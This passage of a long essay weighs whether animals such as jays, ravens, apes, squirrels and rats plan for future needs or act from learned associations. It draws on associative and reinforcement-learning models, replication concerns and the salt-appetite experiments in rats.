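### Few animals and few laboratories

Small samples weaken some of these experiments more than others. If one ape repeatedly picks the right tool, that shows at least one ape can do it, just as Nammei's behaviour shows that at least one elephant can cover two openings. Neither result shows that the ability is typical of the species. The breakfast experiment provides weaker evidence because it tested each jay on only one evening. Its result is an average of eight birds, and one or two unusual birds could change it a good deal. The single unrewarded test makes the experiment convincing, since jays tested on more evenings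 could learn from the results of their earlier storing. The only good way to make the result more precise is therefore to test more jays.

Most of the evidence on jays also comes from Clayton's group at Cambridge, which carried out the breakfast experiments, both satiety experiments and the later tests of Eurasian jays. This isn't a reason to distrust the findings, and the group has published results that count against its earlier ones. But the experiments shared housing, handling and hand-raised birds, all of which could affect how jays cache, and another laboratory might not reproduce these conditions.

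Work on how jays protect their food stores shows why experiments need repeating. Pendleton and Clayton report that scrub-jays that had stolen food moved 28 to 44 per cent of their own caches after another bird watched them hide food, and only 6 to 8 per cent after hiding it in private. Since the behaviour depends on having been a thief, it looks like preparation for a future theft. Researchers had reported related effects in Eurasian jays, which seemed to take account of what a watching bird could see or wanted to eat. But *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* describes five experiments, including repetitions of the earlier work, in which the jays hardly responded to either. eLife's *Are jays as smart as they seem?* concludes that the result raises questions about how repeatable food-hiding experiments are across the crow family.

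The delays in these experiments were also short. The longest was 17 hours, for the ravens, while a squirrel that buries an acorn in October may not need it for 100 days. An animal could foresee what it will need tomorrow without foreseeing what it will need in winter.

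## Whether learned associations explain the planning experiments

Most planning experiments leave open whether the animals were repeating what had worked before. Saying that a raven "just learned" to pick the right object explains little until someone specifies the learning and shows that it would be enough to produce that choice. Researchers have therefore built computer models of associative learning and used them to simulate apes, ravens and jays in the published experiments.

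### How a stone becomes worth more than food

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated Mulcahy and Call's apes, which saved tools, and the ravens that saved stones and tokens. In his model an animal sees a stimulus $S$, performs a behaviour $B$ and meets a new stimulus $S'$. It stores two kinds of number. The first, $v_{S \to B}$, is the value of performing $B$ on seeing $S$. The second, $w_S$, is the secondary reward of $S$ itself. After each step both numbers move towards the worth of what came next:

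$$\Delta v_{S \to B} = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S \to B})$$

$$\Delta w_S = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S)$$

Here $u_{S'}$ is the inborn primary reward of the new stimulus and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which Lind set at 0.2. The second equation is the temporal-difference rule with a discount factor of 1.

Suppose a raven takes a stone, comes to an apparatus, drops the stone in and gets food. Lind gave this food a primary reward of 6 and started every behaviour at a value of 1. If the secondary rewards start at zero, and we ignore the small cost he attached to each action, training changes the numbers as follows:

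| Training trials | Secondary reward of the apparatus | Value of taking the stone | Secondary reward of the stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 3.15 | 2.98 |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 | 5.98 |

On the first trial, taking the stone loses value because it leads only to an apparatus that isn't yet worth anything. From the second trial on, the apparatus has some secondary reward, which increases the value of the stone. The real ravens had at least eight training trials with the stone and 35 with the token, so the last two rows show roughly what a simulated bird would have learned by the start of testing.

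The simulated animal chooses each option with a probability proportional to $e^{v}$. Lind gave the small, immediate food reward a value of 2. After eight training trials, the simulated raven is about three times as likely to take the stone as the food, and after 35 trials it is about fifty times as likely to take the token. It gives up food it could eat now without thinking about a later meal.

This depends on secondary reward. Lind also ran a simpler model that stores only $v$ and learns only from primary reward. Since no food came directly after taking the stone, the value of taking it dropped towards zero, and these simulated ravens took the small food more and more often.

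The model also doesn't require ravens to have a special ability to cope with a delay of 17 hours. The raven learns the stone's value during training, when food follows within moments, and Lind points out that animals remember such values for a very long time.

### How well the simulations matched

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each study. The simulated ravens usually chose the right object, did slightly worse when a small piece of food lay beside it, and were almost perfect in the final test, which had no delay. The simulated apes improved over the first two tests and got worse when the useful tool changed from a tube to a hook. They also did worse than the simulated ravens, as the real apes had, although the model did not assume that the species differed in intelligence.

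The difference came from the training. The apes had fewer training trials overall, and only the ravens had a session in which they could learn that the other objects were useless. Lind assumed that this session amounted to five unrewarded attempts, which would cut the value of taking a useless object from 1 to about 0.33. For a raven with eight training trials that chooses between the stone and three useless objects, this lower value raises the chance of picking the stone on its first try from about 74 to 85 per cent.

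The simulations did not match the animals' behaviour perfectly. Real ravens did better with the stone than simulated ones, perhaps because these hand-raised birds had a lot of experience with objects and experiments. With the token, the small piece of food distracted the real birds more than the model predicted. The worst mismatch was in Mulcahy and Call's control experiment, where apes got food for bringing back a tool they had no use for. They brought it back in only 2 of 16 trials, less often than the simulated apes. Lind could reduce the gap by giving the behaviour a larger penalty in the simulation, but he thinks the control result is hard to interpret anyway.

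Some of the agreement also depends on values that Lind had to choose. The experimenters never tested how much more the ravens liked the large reward than the small one, so Lind set the large reward at 6 and the small one at 2. If the small reward had been worth 4, a simulated raven with only eight training trials would have chosen it over the stone about 70 per cent of the time.

### The dispute over the ravens

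Kabadayi and Osvath anticipated this kind of objection and made two arguments against it in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*. The ravens chose the useful object on all eight of their first trials, before the test itself could have taught them anything. They also seemed to take account of time. When the tray also held a small piece of food, they chose the stone or token in about 73 per cent of trials with a 15-minute delay and in every trial without one. Kabadayi and Osvath reasoned that the delay should have made no difference if the object simply had a fixed value.

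Alice Auersperg, who studies animal cognition in Vienna, told Gizmodo that the choice between the object and the small food showed the ravens were doing more than picking something they associated with food. Jonathan Redshaw at first told Scientific American that the results implied flexible planning "may have evolved at least twice", but later in 2017 he published a critique with Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf. As Boeckle and colleagues summarise the concern, the ravens may have chosen an object because it had a higher present value than the others, without imagining its future use. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, agreed that the study does not demonstrate planning.

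Lind's simulations are a fairly good answer to both of the experimenters' arguments. In the simulations, training alone makes the right first choice likely. They also reproduce the effect of the delay. In the delayed tests, a raven took the object twice, once from the tray and again when it could use the object, and only the second was rewarded, whereas without the delay food followed every time the raven took the object. The test without a delay also came last, after many more rewarded trials.

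In reply, *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018) defended the claim that ravens plan. It defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal can't currently sense, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind points out that his simulated ravens meet this definition, although they can't imagine anything. The dispute is therefore partly about what to call planning.

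The New Caledonian crows' choices are harder to explain with Lind's model. Every tool offered had brought them food before, and the stick had done so most often in the delayed procedure. A crow that chose only by each object's value should have kept choosing the stick. Three of the four crows chose the correct tool in 9, 7 and 7 of 10 trials, and the fourth did so in 3, when the chance of guessing correctly was one in five. Taylor and Suddendorf, two of the critics of the raven study, helped design this experiment.

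A more elaborate associative model might still succeed. If a crow kept some trace of the apparatus it had just seen, it could learn one response to "platform and stone" and another to "dispenser and hook". Lind and Vinken (2021), in *Can associative learning be the general process for intelligent behavior*, had to add such a short-term memory trace before a later model could solve one of their tests. In the crows, the trace would have to last five minutes. Boeckle and colleagues think an associative explanation is unlikely but accept that they cannot completely rule it out.

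They also cite a 2018 study of children that supports the critics' concern. The children chose between two objects that had both been rewarding, only one of which would solve a problem they had seen. Those under five chose at random, even though they remembered the problem. The usual test offers one valuable object among several worthless ones, so a young child or a raven could pass it by association alone.

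### A simulated jay

Lind's model doesn't include hunger that changes over time, so it can't simulate the experiments on storing food. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) presents a model that can. Its simulated jay has three main parts.

The first is a separate hunger level, between 0 and 1, for each food. Eating peanuts lowers the hunger for peanuts while they are in the stomach, and then it climbs back towards 1. This makes the bird less inclined to eat or store a food it has just filled up on.

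The second is a memory of what the bird stored, where and how long ago. Storing a cricket in a tray creates a link between that tray and crickets. Over time, the link moves through seven layers in sequence, so the layer that responds when the bird sees the tray again indicates how old the cricket is. If the bird finds that three-day-old crickets have rotted, it becomes less likely to search for crickets of that age, even in a tray it has not yet checked.

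The third part is a set of adjustable caching weights. Each weight $w$, between 0 and 1, says how strongly the bird prefers to store a certain food in a certain place. When it later looks for the food there, the weight changes by

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} +\alpha_1\, p\,(1-w) & \text{if it finds fresh food} \\ -\alpha_2\, w & \text{if the food has gone} \\ -\alpha_3\, w & \text{if the food has spoiled} \end{cases}$$

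where the $\alpha$s are learning rates and $p$ is the bird's current preference for eating that food. The outcome can affect a decision made a day or more earlier because seeing the tray reactivates the memory of what the bird put there.

This can explain why Correia's scrub-jays began to store a food they were already full of. Suppose both foods start with a weight of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. When the jay gets its stores back, it is full of kibble, so $p$ is 0.8 for peanuts and 0.1 for kibble. After it recovers one of each, the weight is 0.58 for peanuts and 0.51 for kibble. Next time it will be more inclined to store peanuts than before, without predicting what it will want.

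The same rule can't explain the breakfast experiment, in which the jays had no earlier stores to learn from. Brea and colleagues therefore added a rule that slowly raises the weight for storing a food in the bird's present surroundings whenever the bird is extremely hungry for that food. With a time constant of 300 minutes, which is within the range they allowed, three hungry two-hour mornings in one room raise the weight about 70 per cent of the way to its maximum.

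This second rule is an inborn response to scarcity that is not driven by reward, and the breakfast experiment could not rule out such a response. The model therefore explains the planning experiments by learned associations plus an inherited rule, and the inherited rule accounts for the result that is hardest to explain by learning.

### Twenty-eight experiments

Brea and colleagues compared the model with 1,568 numbers from 28 published experiments on jays. They counted an experiment as reproduced if its main statistical tests gave the same results, significant or non-significant, as they had for the real birds. With the original numbers of birds, 48 to 55 per cent of simulated experiments met this standard on average. With ten times as many birds, the model reproduced 85 to 90 per cent of the main tests.

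The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong, because many of the experiments used so few birds that even a perfect model would often miss a result by chance. If the model is right, repeats of many of the original experiments with the same number of birds would also be about as likely to fail as to succeed.

Each part of the model improved its fit to some of the experiments. Without adjustable caching weights, the model did worse only on the 11 planning experiments. Removing the memory as well made it worse on the memory experiments, and removing hunger too made it worse on the experiments in which the birds had eaten their fill of one food. When the urge to store a food depended on how much of it the bird had recently stored instead of on hunger, the model fitted one of these last experiments better but two others worse.

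Brea and colleagues also built a version that plans. Instead of adjustable weights, it keeps a record of the trays seen, the level of hunger and what was found. Before storing food, it looks for similar past occasions and replays what followed. It then favours storing food in places where it was later hungry or found fresh food. This version did no better than the one with adjustable weights, so the 28 experiments give no reason to prefer planning as an explanation and little reason to reject it. Replaying the past is also only one way to plan.

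The largest weakness is that Brea and colleagues fitted the model separately to nearly every experiment. The versions they compared have between 8 and 45 adjustable parameters, while one of the breakfast experiments provided only five numbers to fit. When they required the same parameter values for all 28 experiments, the models failed to capture how much the results varied between experiments. Season or some other unmeasured influence may explain the variation. So for most experiments, a jay without foresight could behave as the real ones did, but Brea and colleagues have not shown that a single kind of jay without foresight could do so in all of them.

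They suggest that the Canada jays may have failed the breakfast test because there were only six of them, although a small sample doesn't easily explain a reversed preference.

### Compensatory caching against planning

The inherited rule in Brea's model is a version of the compensatory caching hypothesis, which Sara Shettleworth had suggested to explain the breakfast results. Under this hypothesis, birds tend to store a food in places where they have seldom found it. This spreads their supplies more evenly, so a thief that raids one place gets less of any single food. Observations of wild American crows, which carry walnuts up to two kilometres from the tree before burying them, give the hypothesis some support.

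In the breakfast experiment this tendency and planning lead to the same choice, because the room that had been empty in the past was also the one that would be empty the next day. Amodio and colleagues separated the two by letting the food and the room change on different cycles. On nine mornings a Eurasian jay visited one of three compartments in rotation. In the second of their two experiments, it found powdered food there every other day. On the ninth afternoon it could store whole nuts in all three. For a jay that found food on the first day, the pattern was:

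| Compartment | Its three mornings | Next visit due | Expected then | Nuts hidden by three jays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Food, none, food | Day 10 | No food | 20 |
| Second | None, food, none | Day 11 | Food | 17 |
| Third | Food, none, food | Day 12 | No food | 17 |

A compensating jay should prefer the second compartment, which was empty on two mornings out of three. A planning jay should prefer the first, where it would next go hungry, or the first and third if it looked further ahead. Three other jays had the opposite sequence of food and no food, which swaps the predictions. They hid 7 nuts in the first compartment, 4 in the second and 15 in the third, which looks more like compensation than planning.

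Amodio and colleagues analysed the results with a Bayesian model comparison, which starts by treating several explanations as equally likely, then shifts probability towards those that made the observed numbers more likely. The final probabilities were 0.72 for an even spread across compartments, 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for planning. An even spread was therefore only 4.5 times as probable as compensatory caching, but compensatory caching was about 80 times as probable as planning.

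In the researchers' first experiment, the food alternated between peanuts and macadamia nuts. The most probable explanation, at 0.997, was that each jay had its own favourite food and ignored the compartments. Planning had a probability of 0.0014 and compensation 0.00001, but this order reversed when the researchers left out one bird. Of the six jays tested, one hid nothing and another hid a single nut.

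These results count less against Brea's inherited rule than they appear to. The rule applies only when hunger exceeds 0.99. Even at the fastest setting, a jay that starts with no hunger needs almost four hours without food to reach that level. Amodio's jays had gone without food for about an hour and a half and then spent 15 minutes in a compartment, so the rule would probably never have applied. The model would then predict the even spread that the second experiment found.

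The planning account cannot explain the failure in the same way, although Amodio and colleagues suggest other reasons why a bird that plans might fail the test. The jays may have needed more or longer visits to learn the pattern, and food that comes and goes every other day is very different from the acorn crop these birds depend on. With six birds and a single test each, the experiments could detect only a large effect.

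### What would tell planning from association

The success of an associative model shows that association could have produced the behaviour, but not that it did. One of Brea's two versions includes planning and the other doesn't, yet they fit the experiments about equally well. Association isn't always the safer assumption, either. Lind's model can't reproduce the behaviour of rats that stopped pressing a lever once its pellets had made them ill, because in that model the value of pressing changes only when the rat presses again.

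A similar test would work for tools. Boeckle and colleagues suggest removing or destroying the apparatus while the crow watches, before it chooses. A crow that chooses the tool for its later use should switch to the small piece of food at once. In Lind's model, an animal that valued the tool at 5.98 would waste about five choices on it before its value fell below the food's. An immediate switch would be good evidence of model-based planning, though not of foresight about a need the crow does not currently feel.

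For research on memory, Zentall recommends a different safeguard, which is to ask the animal an unexpected question. In one experiment, pigeons learned to peck a red light if they had just eaten and a green light if they had not. The experimenters then gave them this choice without warning during another task. The pigeons chose correctly more than 66 per cent of the time, and more than 80 per cent when the outcome had been the opposite of what they were used to. They could not have prepared the answer in advance. An experiment on planning could likewise give an animal information before it can know that the information will be useful.

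For jays, the test must also rule out the inherited rule about hunger. Combining the breakfast and satiety experiments would not rule it out. If a jay was always full of kibble but hungry for peanuts in one room, Brea's rule would raise the weight for peanuts there, and a planner would also store peanuts there.

An experiment with a lamp could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a jay spends equally many hungry mornings in each of two rooms, and every evening a lamp by one of the doors shows where it will be the next day. Until the test, the jay gets only powdered food, so it can't store anything. On the test evening, it gets whole nuts and can enter both rooms. Brea's rule predicts no preference, because the jay has been equally hungry in both. A planner should store more in the room where it will wake up hungry. For half the birds, the lamp should mark the room they will not be in,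 in case jays like to store food near a light. If the jays stored more in the room where the lamp indicated they would wake up, explaining this by learned association would require an association that had formed across a whole night and then affected an action the birds had never performed there.

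## What planning uses besides reward

A jay that passed the lamp test would still be seeking food, so we wouldn't need to assume that planners want something other than reward. In reinforcement learning, planning and habit serve the same goal. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2020) explains that both estimate the total future reward an action will bring, but calculate it differently. AlphaZero's reward depended only on the game's result, and it searched through future moves to win.

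Planning needs abilities that a reward signal can't supply. To plan for January, a squirrel needs a model of cause and effect to predict that a nut it buries will still be there later, and memory for particular events to recall where it put each one. It also has to evaluate imagined outcomes, so that it can judge how good the nut will be when it is hungrier than it is now, and control its impulses so that it doesn't eat the nut in the meantime.

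A reward contains too little information to teach a model. From a reward of 1, the squirrel can learn that something went well, but not that there were acorns under the oak. It can learn that by comparing what it expected to find with what it found. Let $T$ be its estimate of the probability that a certain action leads to a certain result. In a simple version of such learning, each time the result occurs,

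$$\Delta T = \eta\,(1 - T)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the estimates for the other possible results shrink to match. If the squirrel puts the chance of acorns at 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.2, finding some raises its estimate to 0.6. The rule contains no reward, so it works equally well in a squirrel too full to care about acorns.

### Learning a maze without food

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that learning only strengthened links between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favourite comparison, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. Edward Tolman thought rats learned more than this, and he and Charles Honzik tested the idea with rats in a maze.

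*Tell me why* describes their three groups of hungry rats. The first group found food at the end of the maze from the first day and got steadily faster. The second never found food and improved little. The third found no food until the eleventh day, then caught up with the first group and even became faster. They had apparently been learning the maze all along, but had no reason to hurry until there was food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

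The simplest form of temporal-difference learning can't easily explain such a rapid improvement, because it would spread information about the food back by only one junction per run. A rat that already knows where each turn leads can use that information at every junction at once.

Getting out of the maze was itself a small reward, so some of what the rats learned during the ten days may have been ordinary value. But the second group got out of the maze too, and the reward was too small to make them hurry. It is therefore unlikely to explain why the third group overtook rats that had always found food.

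Latent learning also occurred when doors stopped the rats from turning back. But *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* reports that the way rats first explored a maze greatly affected how they later learned to find a reward in it. A successor representation is a record of how often an animal that starts in one place goes on to reach each of the others, with later visits counting for less. An animal that has this record and knows where the food is can immediately work out the value of every place, so rats could show latent learning without searching through a map. The record depends on the routes the animal has taken, so rats that explore a maze differently form different records.

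Tolman also made the bolder claim that rats have a mental map good enough to find shortcuts with. He and his colleagues tested this by training 56 rats to reach food by a winding route, then blocking the route and offering them other paths. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of this experiment and its successors, finds that the experiment replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting. In the original experiment, the only lamp in the room stood behind the food, so a rat could have found a shortcut by heading for the light. The evidence that rats can learn without reward what leads to what is therefore better than the evidence that they can work out routes they have never taken.

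### Searching a tree or looking up a value

An agent can choose actions using a model, which is called model-based control, or using stored values, which is called model-free control. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that the brain uses both and switches between them.

Suppose a hungry squirrel leaves its nest on a January morning. It can dig up acorns under an oak, which are worth 8, or climb a pine and eat the seeds from its cones, which are worth 5:

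```
Nest
 |-- go to the oak
 |     |-- dig ......... acorns (8)
 |     |-- climb ....... nothing (0)
 |
 |-- go to the pine
       |-- dig ......... nothing (0)
       |-- climb ....... seeds (5)
```

A model-based squirrel works backwards through this decision tree. Its best action at the oak is to dig, which is worth 8, so with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, going to the oak is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Going to the pine is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the squirrel goes to the oak. An experienced model-free squirrel has stored the same two values, so it goes to the oak too. But it has no record of where the values came from, or that the larger one has anything to do with acorns.

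Now suppose the squirrel eats some acorns elsewhere and falls ill, so that acorns are worth −2 to it. The model-based squirrel changes one number in its tree. Going to the oak is now worth 0 at best, so it goes to the pine the next morning. The model-free squirrel still has 7.2 stored for the oak. If each experience moves its estimates halfway towards the new result, it will go to the oak and eat bad acorns on three more mornings before the value of going there falls to 2.7, below that of the pine.

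The drawback of a tree is that it can require too much calculation. This one has only four endings, but a squirrel that considered one two-way choice a day for 100 days would face about 10^30 endings. It would have to ignore nearly all of them or group the days into larger steps, and either could lead to mistakes.

The rats that stopped pressing a lever after its pellets had made them ill were acting like the model-based squirrel, and the heavily trained rats that kept pressing were acting like the model-free one. Experiments on brain damage suggest that planning and habit depend on different circuits. Drummond and Niv report that after damage to the dorsolateral striatum, even heavily trained rats pressed less once the food had lost its value. After damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, even moderately trained rats kept pressing. Dopamine signals that carry reward prediction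 errors adjust learning in the habit circuit. Learning in the planning circuit seems not to depend on dopamine, although Drummond and Niv mention recent evidence that this may be too simple.

Heavy training doesn't always produce a habit. Rats that have learned two actions for two different foods keep adjusting their behaviour when the value of the foods changes. A rat can also plan one part of a sequence and do another by habit. Balleine and colleagues (2005) trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. In a test after a full meal, the rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less.

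Daw, Niv and Dayan explain these results by proposing that each system estimates both the value of an action and how far that estimate could be wrong, and that the brain relies on the more certain system. Early in training the tree is more certain, because one new fact improves every calculation that uses it, whereas stored values improve slowly. With practice the stored values become accurate, but every step of a search still adds some error. Pulling the chain is the step just before the food, so the tree remains more reliable there. Pressing the lever is one step earlier, so the brain comes to rely on the stored value instead. But some of the evidence is weak. In one experiment they cite, heavily trained rats went less often to the food tray once the food had lost its value, but the effect was significant only when the experimenters pooled the normal rats with two groups that had brain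 damage.

*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) offers another explanation for the rats that kept pressing. After hundreds of pellets, a rat might still predict an outcome, but only vaguely, as something tasty. Learning to associate the pellets' exact taste with illness would not change that prediction. A rat's failure to adjust is therefore weaker evidence that it acts from habit than an immediate adjustment is that it uses a model.

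If Daw, Niv and Dayan are right, a squirrel is more likely to plan when it digs up a nut in January than when it buries one in October. The meal is one step away in January but 100 days away in October, and searching that far ahead accumulates a lot of error. A squirrel in its first autumn has never experienced winter, so its search tree doesn't include one.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed that animals can want something they have only ever found disgusting. They squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the mouths of twelve rats whenever a particular metal lever slid into the cage with its own sound. A second lever signalled sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away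 from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of a severe salt shortage. Laboratory rats don't normally run short of salt, so this state was new to them. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. When the salt lever first came out, the rats approached it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They treated the sugar lever as before and almost never approached the third. They didn't taste the salt again until later that day, when they responded with the tongue and paw movements rats make when they like a taste. Once their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less.

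A stored value can't explain this. Suppose each squirt of salt has a reward of −1 and the learning rate is 0.1. After 50 pairings, the value of the lever is about −0.99. Temporal-difference learning changes that value only after an outcome that is better or worse than expected, and the rats had not yet had one while short of salt, so they should have backed away as usual. Multiplying the value by any positive number leaves it negative, so if their need for salt had amplified it, they should have backed away faster. Storing a separate value for each bodily condition doesn't help either, because the rats had never met the lever while short of salt and had no value for that combination.

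An ordinary planner would also fail. Its model would correctly predict salt, but it would estimate the salt's value from past experiences, all of which were of disgust. Rats sometimes fail in this way. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats newly short of salt did not work to obtain it until they had tasted it again.

To want the lever, the rats needed to predict the taste of salt separately from how unpleasant it had been. They also needed an inborn link that makes this taste attractive when the body lacks sodium. The prediction could be simple: Dayan and Berridge suggest that the lever might just activate the parts of the brain that respond to the taste, an idea that goes back to Pavlov. The rats can't have learned the link from their own experience, but natural selection would favour it because wild animals often run short of salt. Kenyan elephants that have chewed salty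 rock in a volcanic cave reportedly follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the same mountain.

Other experiments support this explanation. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had tasted salt mixed with a bitter or sour flavour. When they first became short of salt, they sought out that flavour even when it contained no salt.

### Storing amounts instead of values

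Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, show that a fairly small change to temporal-difference learning is enough to reproduce the salt result. Their simulated animal learns a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food, water or salt, and combines them according to its present needs:

$$V(x) = \sum_i m_i\,V_i(x)$$

Here $V_i(x)$ is the amount of reward $i$ that the animal expects to follow from situation $x$, and $m_i$ is how much it wants that reward now. Suppose the lever predicts one unit of salt. If $m$ for salt is −1 in a normal rat and +1 in one short of salt, the value of the lever changes from −1 to +1 as soon as the need arises. The inborn part is the separate record for salt, which Millidge and colleagues assume is "hardwired", together with the effect of sodium need on its weight. (Keramati and Gutkin's theory of reward as relief from a bodily deficit,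 which *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies to salt, could supply the weight.)

This animal knows how much salt to expect at some point after seeing the lever, but not that the salt comes directly after it. The experiment therefore rules out a single stored value, but it doesn't prove that rats plan. Millidge and colleagues prefer the simpler mechanism partly because even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their bodily needs.

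Recordings of dopamine neurons provide some evidence for it. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 neurons from one monkey and found that some responded more to signals for banana and others more to signals for juice. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024), rats released less dopamine in response to a food signal once they were full, even though they had not experienced the signal and the food together since the meal. The first finding needs repeating in more animals, and the second also fits a model-based explanation.

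The mechanism has limits that a real planner would not have. It can respond immediately to a change in a need only if it keeps a separate record for that need. A squirrel with one record for all food could not avoid acorns while still wanting pine seeds, and it could not change its route after hearing that a tree had fallen.

The rats also acted on a need they felt at the time, so their behaviour is consistent with the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. A squirrel in October would instead have to value food by its hunger in January. In the earlier example with a daily discount factor of 0.98, burying a nut was worth 1.33 and eating it 1 only because the squirrel did this. If it had used its present appetite, the January meal would have been worth 0.13. Two squirrels with the same knowledge and patience could therefore make opposite choices, depending on which hunger they used.

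### Replay and the memory of a single cache

A squirrel that has lived through one winter has very little experience from which to build a model or reliable values. Drummond and Niv point out that when experience is short, the brain could instead recall a particular past event and repeat what worked. In people, this kind of memory depends on the hippocampus, which probably all vertebrates have in some form.

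Many cells in a rat's hippocampus fire only when the rat is in a certain place, so they fire in sequence as the rat runs along a track. In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that when rats paused after a run, the same cells fired again in reverse order, all within a fraction of a second. This is called replay. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and Foster found that before rats set off for a place where they expected a reward, brief sequences of firing tended to trace the path the rats were about to take.

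Replay could let the squirrel learn about winter in far fewer than the 100 winters that simple temporal-difference learning would need. If the squirrel replayed one winter in reverse, it would update each day's value before using it to update the value of the previous day. A single replay would be enough with a learning rate of 1, while a lower rate would require several. Dayan and Berridge mention that a model might train stored values in this way during rest or sleep. If so, what looks like a habit could result from earlier planning.

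None of this shows that any animal replays a season. The rats' runs took seconds, and the rats already wanted the reward they were heading for. Recordings that match a rat's next path also don't establish that the replay caused the choice. And a squirrel in its first autumn can't replay a winter because it hasn't lived through one.

Selmaan Chettih and colleagues (2024) made similar recordings in a bird that stores food, the black-capped chickadee. They recorded from the hippocampus while the birds hid seeds and recovered them. Each time a bird hid a seed, a brief pattern of activity appeared that was specific to that cache, even when another cache was close by. The pattern returned when the bird recovered the seed. This is good evidence that the birds' brains record individual caches, but weaker evidence about why they hide food, because a chickadee could hide seeds on impulse and use its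 memory only when it came back for them.

Healy, Hurly and colleagues (2024), in *The function of episodic memory in animals*, argue that memories of single events are useful to animals because they help with later decisions. They note that the memory of a cache should ideally be used only once, since a bird that has emptied a hiding place gains nothing by returning to it. But a memory can affect what an animal does later without the animal imagining the future. In their example, an animal escapes from a predator and afterwards avoids the place where it happened.

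An animal planning for a season would also need a good sense of when things happen, which seems to be the hardest part. Healy and colleagues describe wild hummingbirds that could find nectar in one artificial flower in the morning and in a different one in the afternoon. The birds usually chose correctly. Their most common mistake was visiting the right flower at the wrong time of day, and they did not readily correct it.

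Boyle and Brown list many proposed functions of memory for events, including finding stored food and providing material for imagining the future, and conclude that nobody has firmly established any of them. Memory for events may even have begun as a by-product of the ability to imagine what might happen. They also note that in birds the hippocampus has fewer connections to the brain regions that combine information from different senses than it does in mammals. A chickadee's memory of hiding a seed may therefore be quite unlike a person's memory of parking a car.

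### Resisting the nut in hand

An animal with a good plan may still fail to follow it. In *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*, Kunčická, Krajčovič and colleagues (2024) found no convincing study of planning for the future in rodents, and suggested that impulsiveness may be hiding an ability to plan. That is possible, but evidence for the ability would have to come from a test in which impulses don't interfere.

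The salt experiment shows how strong such impulses can be. The rats nibbled a metal lever even though it was not salty and pressing it had never produced salt. Similarly, pigs that learn to associate a small object with food start to root at it as they would at the food. A nut is a much better signal of food than a lever, so a squirrel carrying one to a hiding place should be strongly tempted to eat it.

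Unpleasant expectations can distort planning too. Dayan and Berridge cite the suggestion that when a branch of the decision tree seems to lead to something bad, the planner stops exploring it, even if something better lies beyond. A squirrel that planned like this might abandon any plan that began with going without a nut now. If burying is rewarding in itself, the squirrel has less temptation to resist, because what it wants to do now is also the best preparation for winter.

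### Did all of this evolve because it was useful?

A defender of the reward-is-enough hypothesis can accept that planning needs this machinery but reply that animals have it because it helped their ancestors to reproduce. This is almost certainly right for the link between sodium need and the taste of salt, but it may not be right for everything. Boyle and Brown give the example of human brain mechanisms specialised for reading, which are too recent to be a direct product of natural selection. These develop through learning, from parts that evolved for other purposes.

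Where the reply is right, it defends the version of the hypothesis in which reward means fitness and learning happens through natural selection. It is also compatible with the weaker claim that an animal's abilities serve its evolved rewards, provided those rewards can depend on the state of the body and the animal can pursue a reward it has never received. The salt-deprived rats meet both conditions.

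The reply doesn't show that an individual animal acquires these abilities by learning from its own rewards. The rats had never been rewarded for approaching salt, and Tolman's rats learned a maze before there was any food in it. An artificial agent might still develop a model of its world because having one brings more reward, and experiments on rats can't rule that out. The experiments show that rats don't depend on reward in this way, because rats inherit a tendency to learn about their surroundings and some of the standards they use to judge what they find.

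We also can't tell from the reply which animals plan. A brain that can plan takes energy to grow and run, so selection should favour it only where simpler methods, such as an inborn reward for burying food, leave too many squirrels hungry.

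## How humans plan for scarcity

Squirrels inherit a tendency to store food, so they do it even if they have never seen a winter. A farmer can store grain against a disaster her ancestors never met, such as a new crop disease. To do this, she has to imagine a specific event that hasn't happened, compare it with other possible events, and prepare for a need she has never felt.

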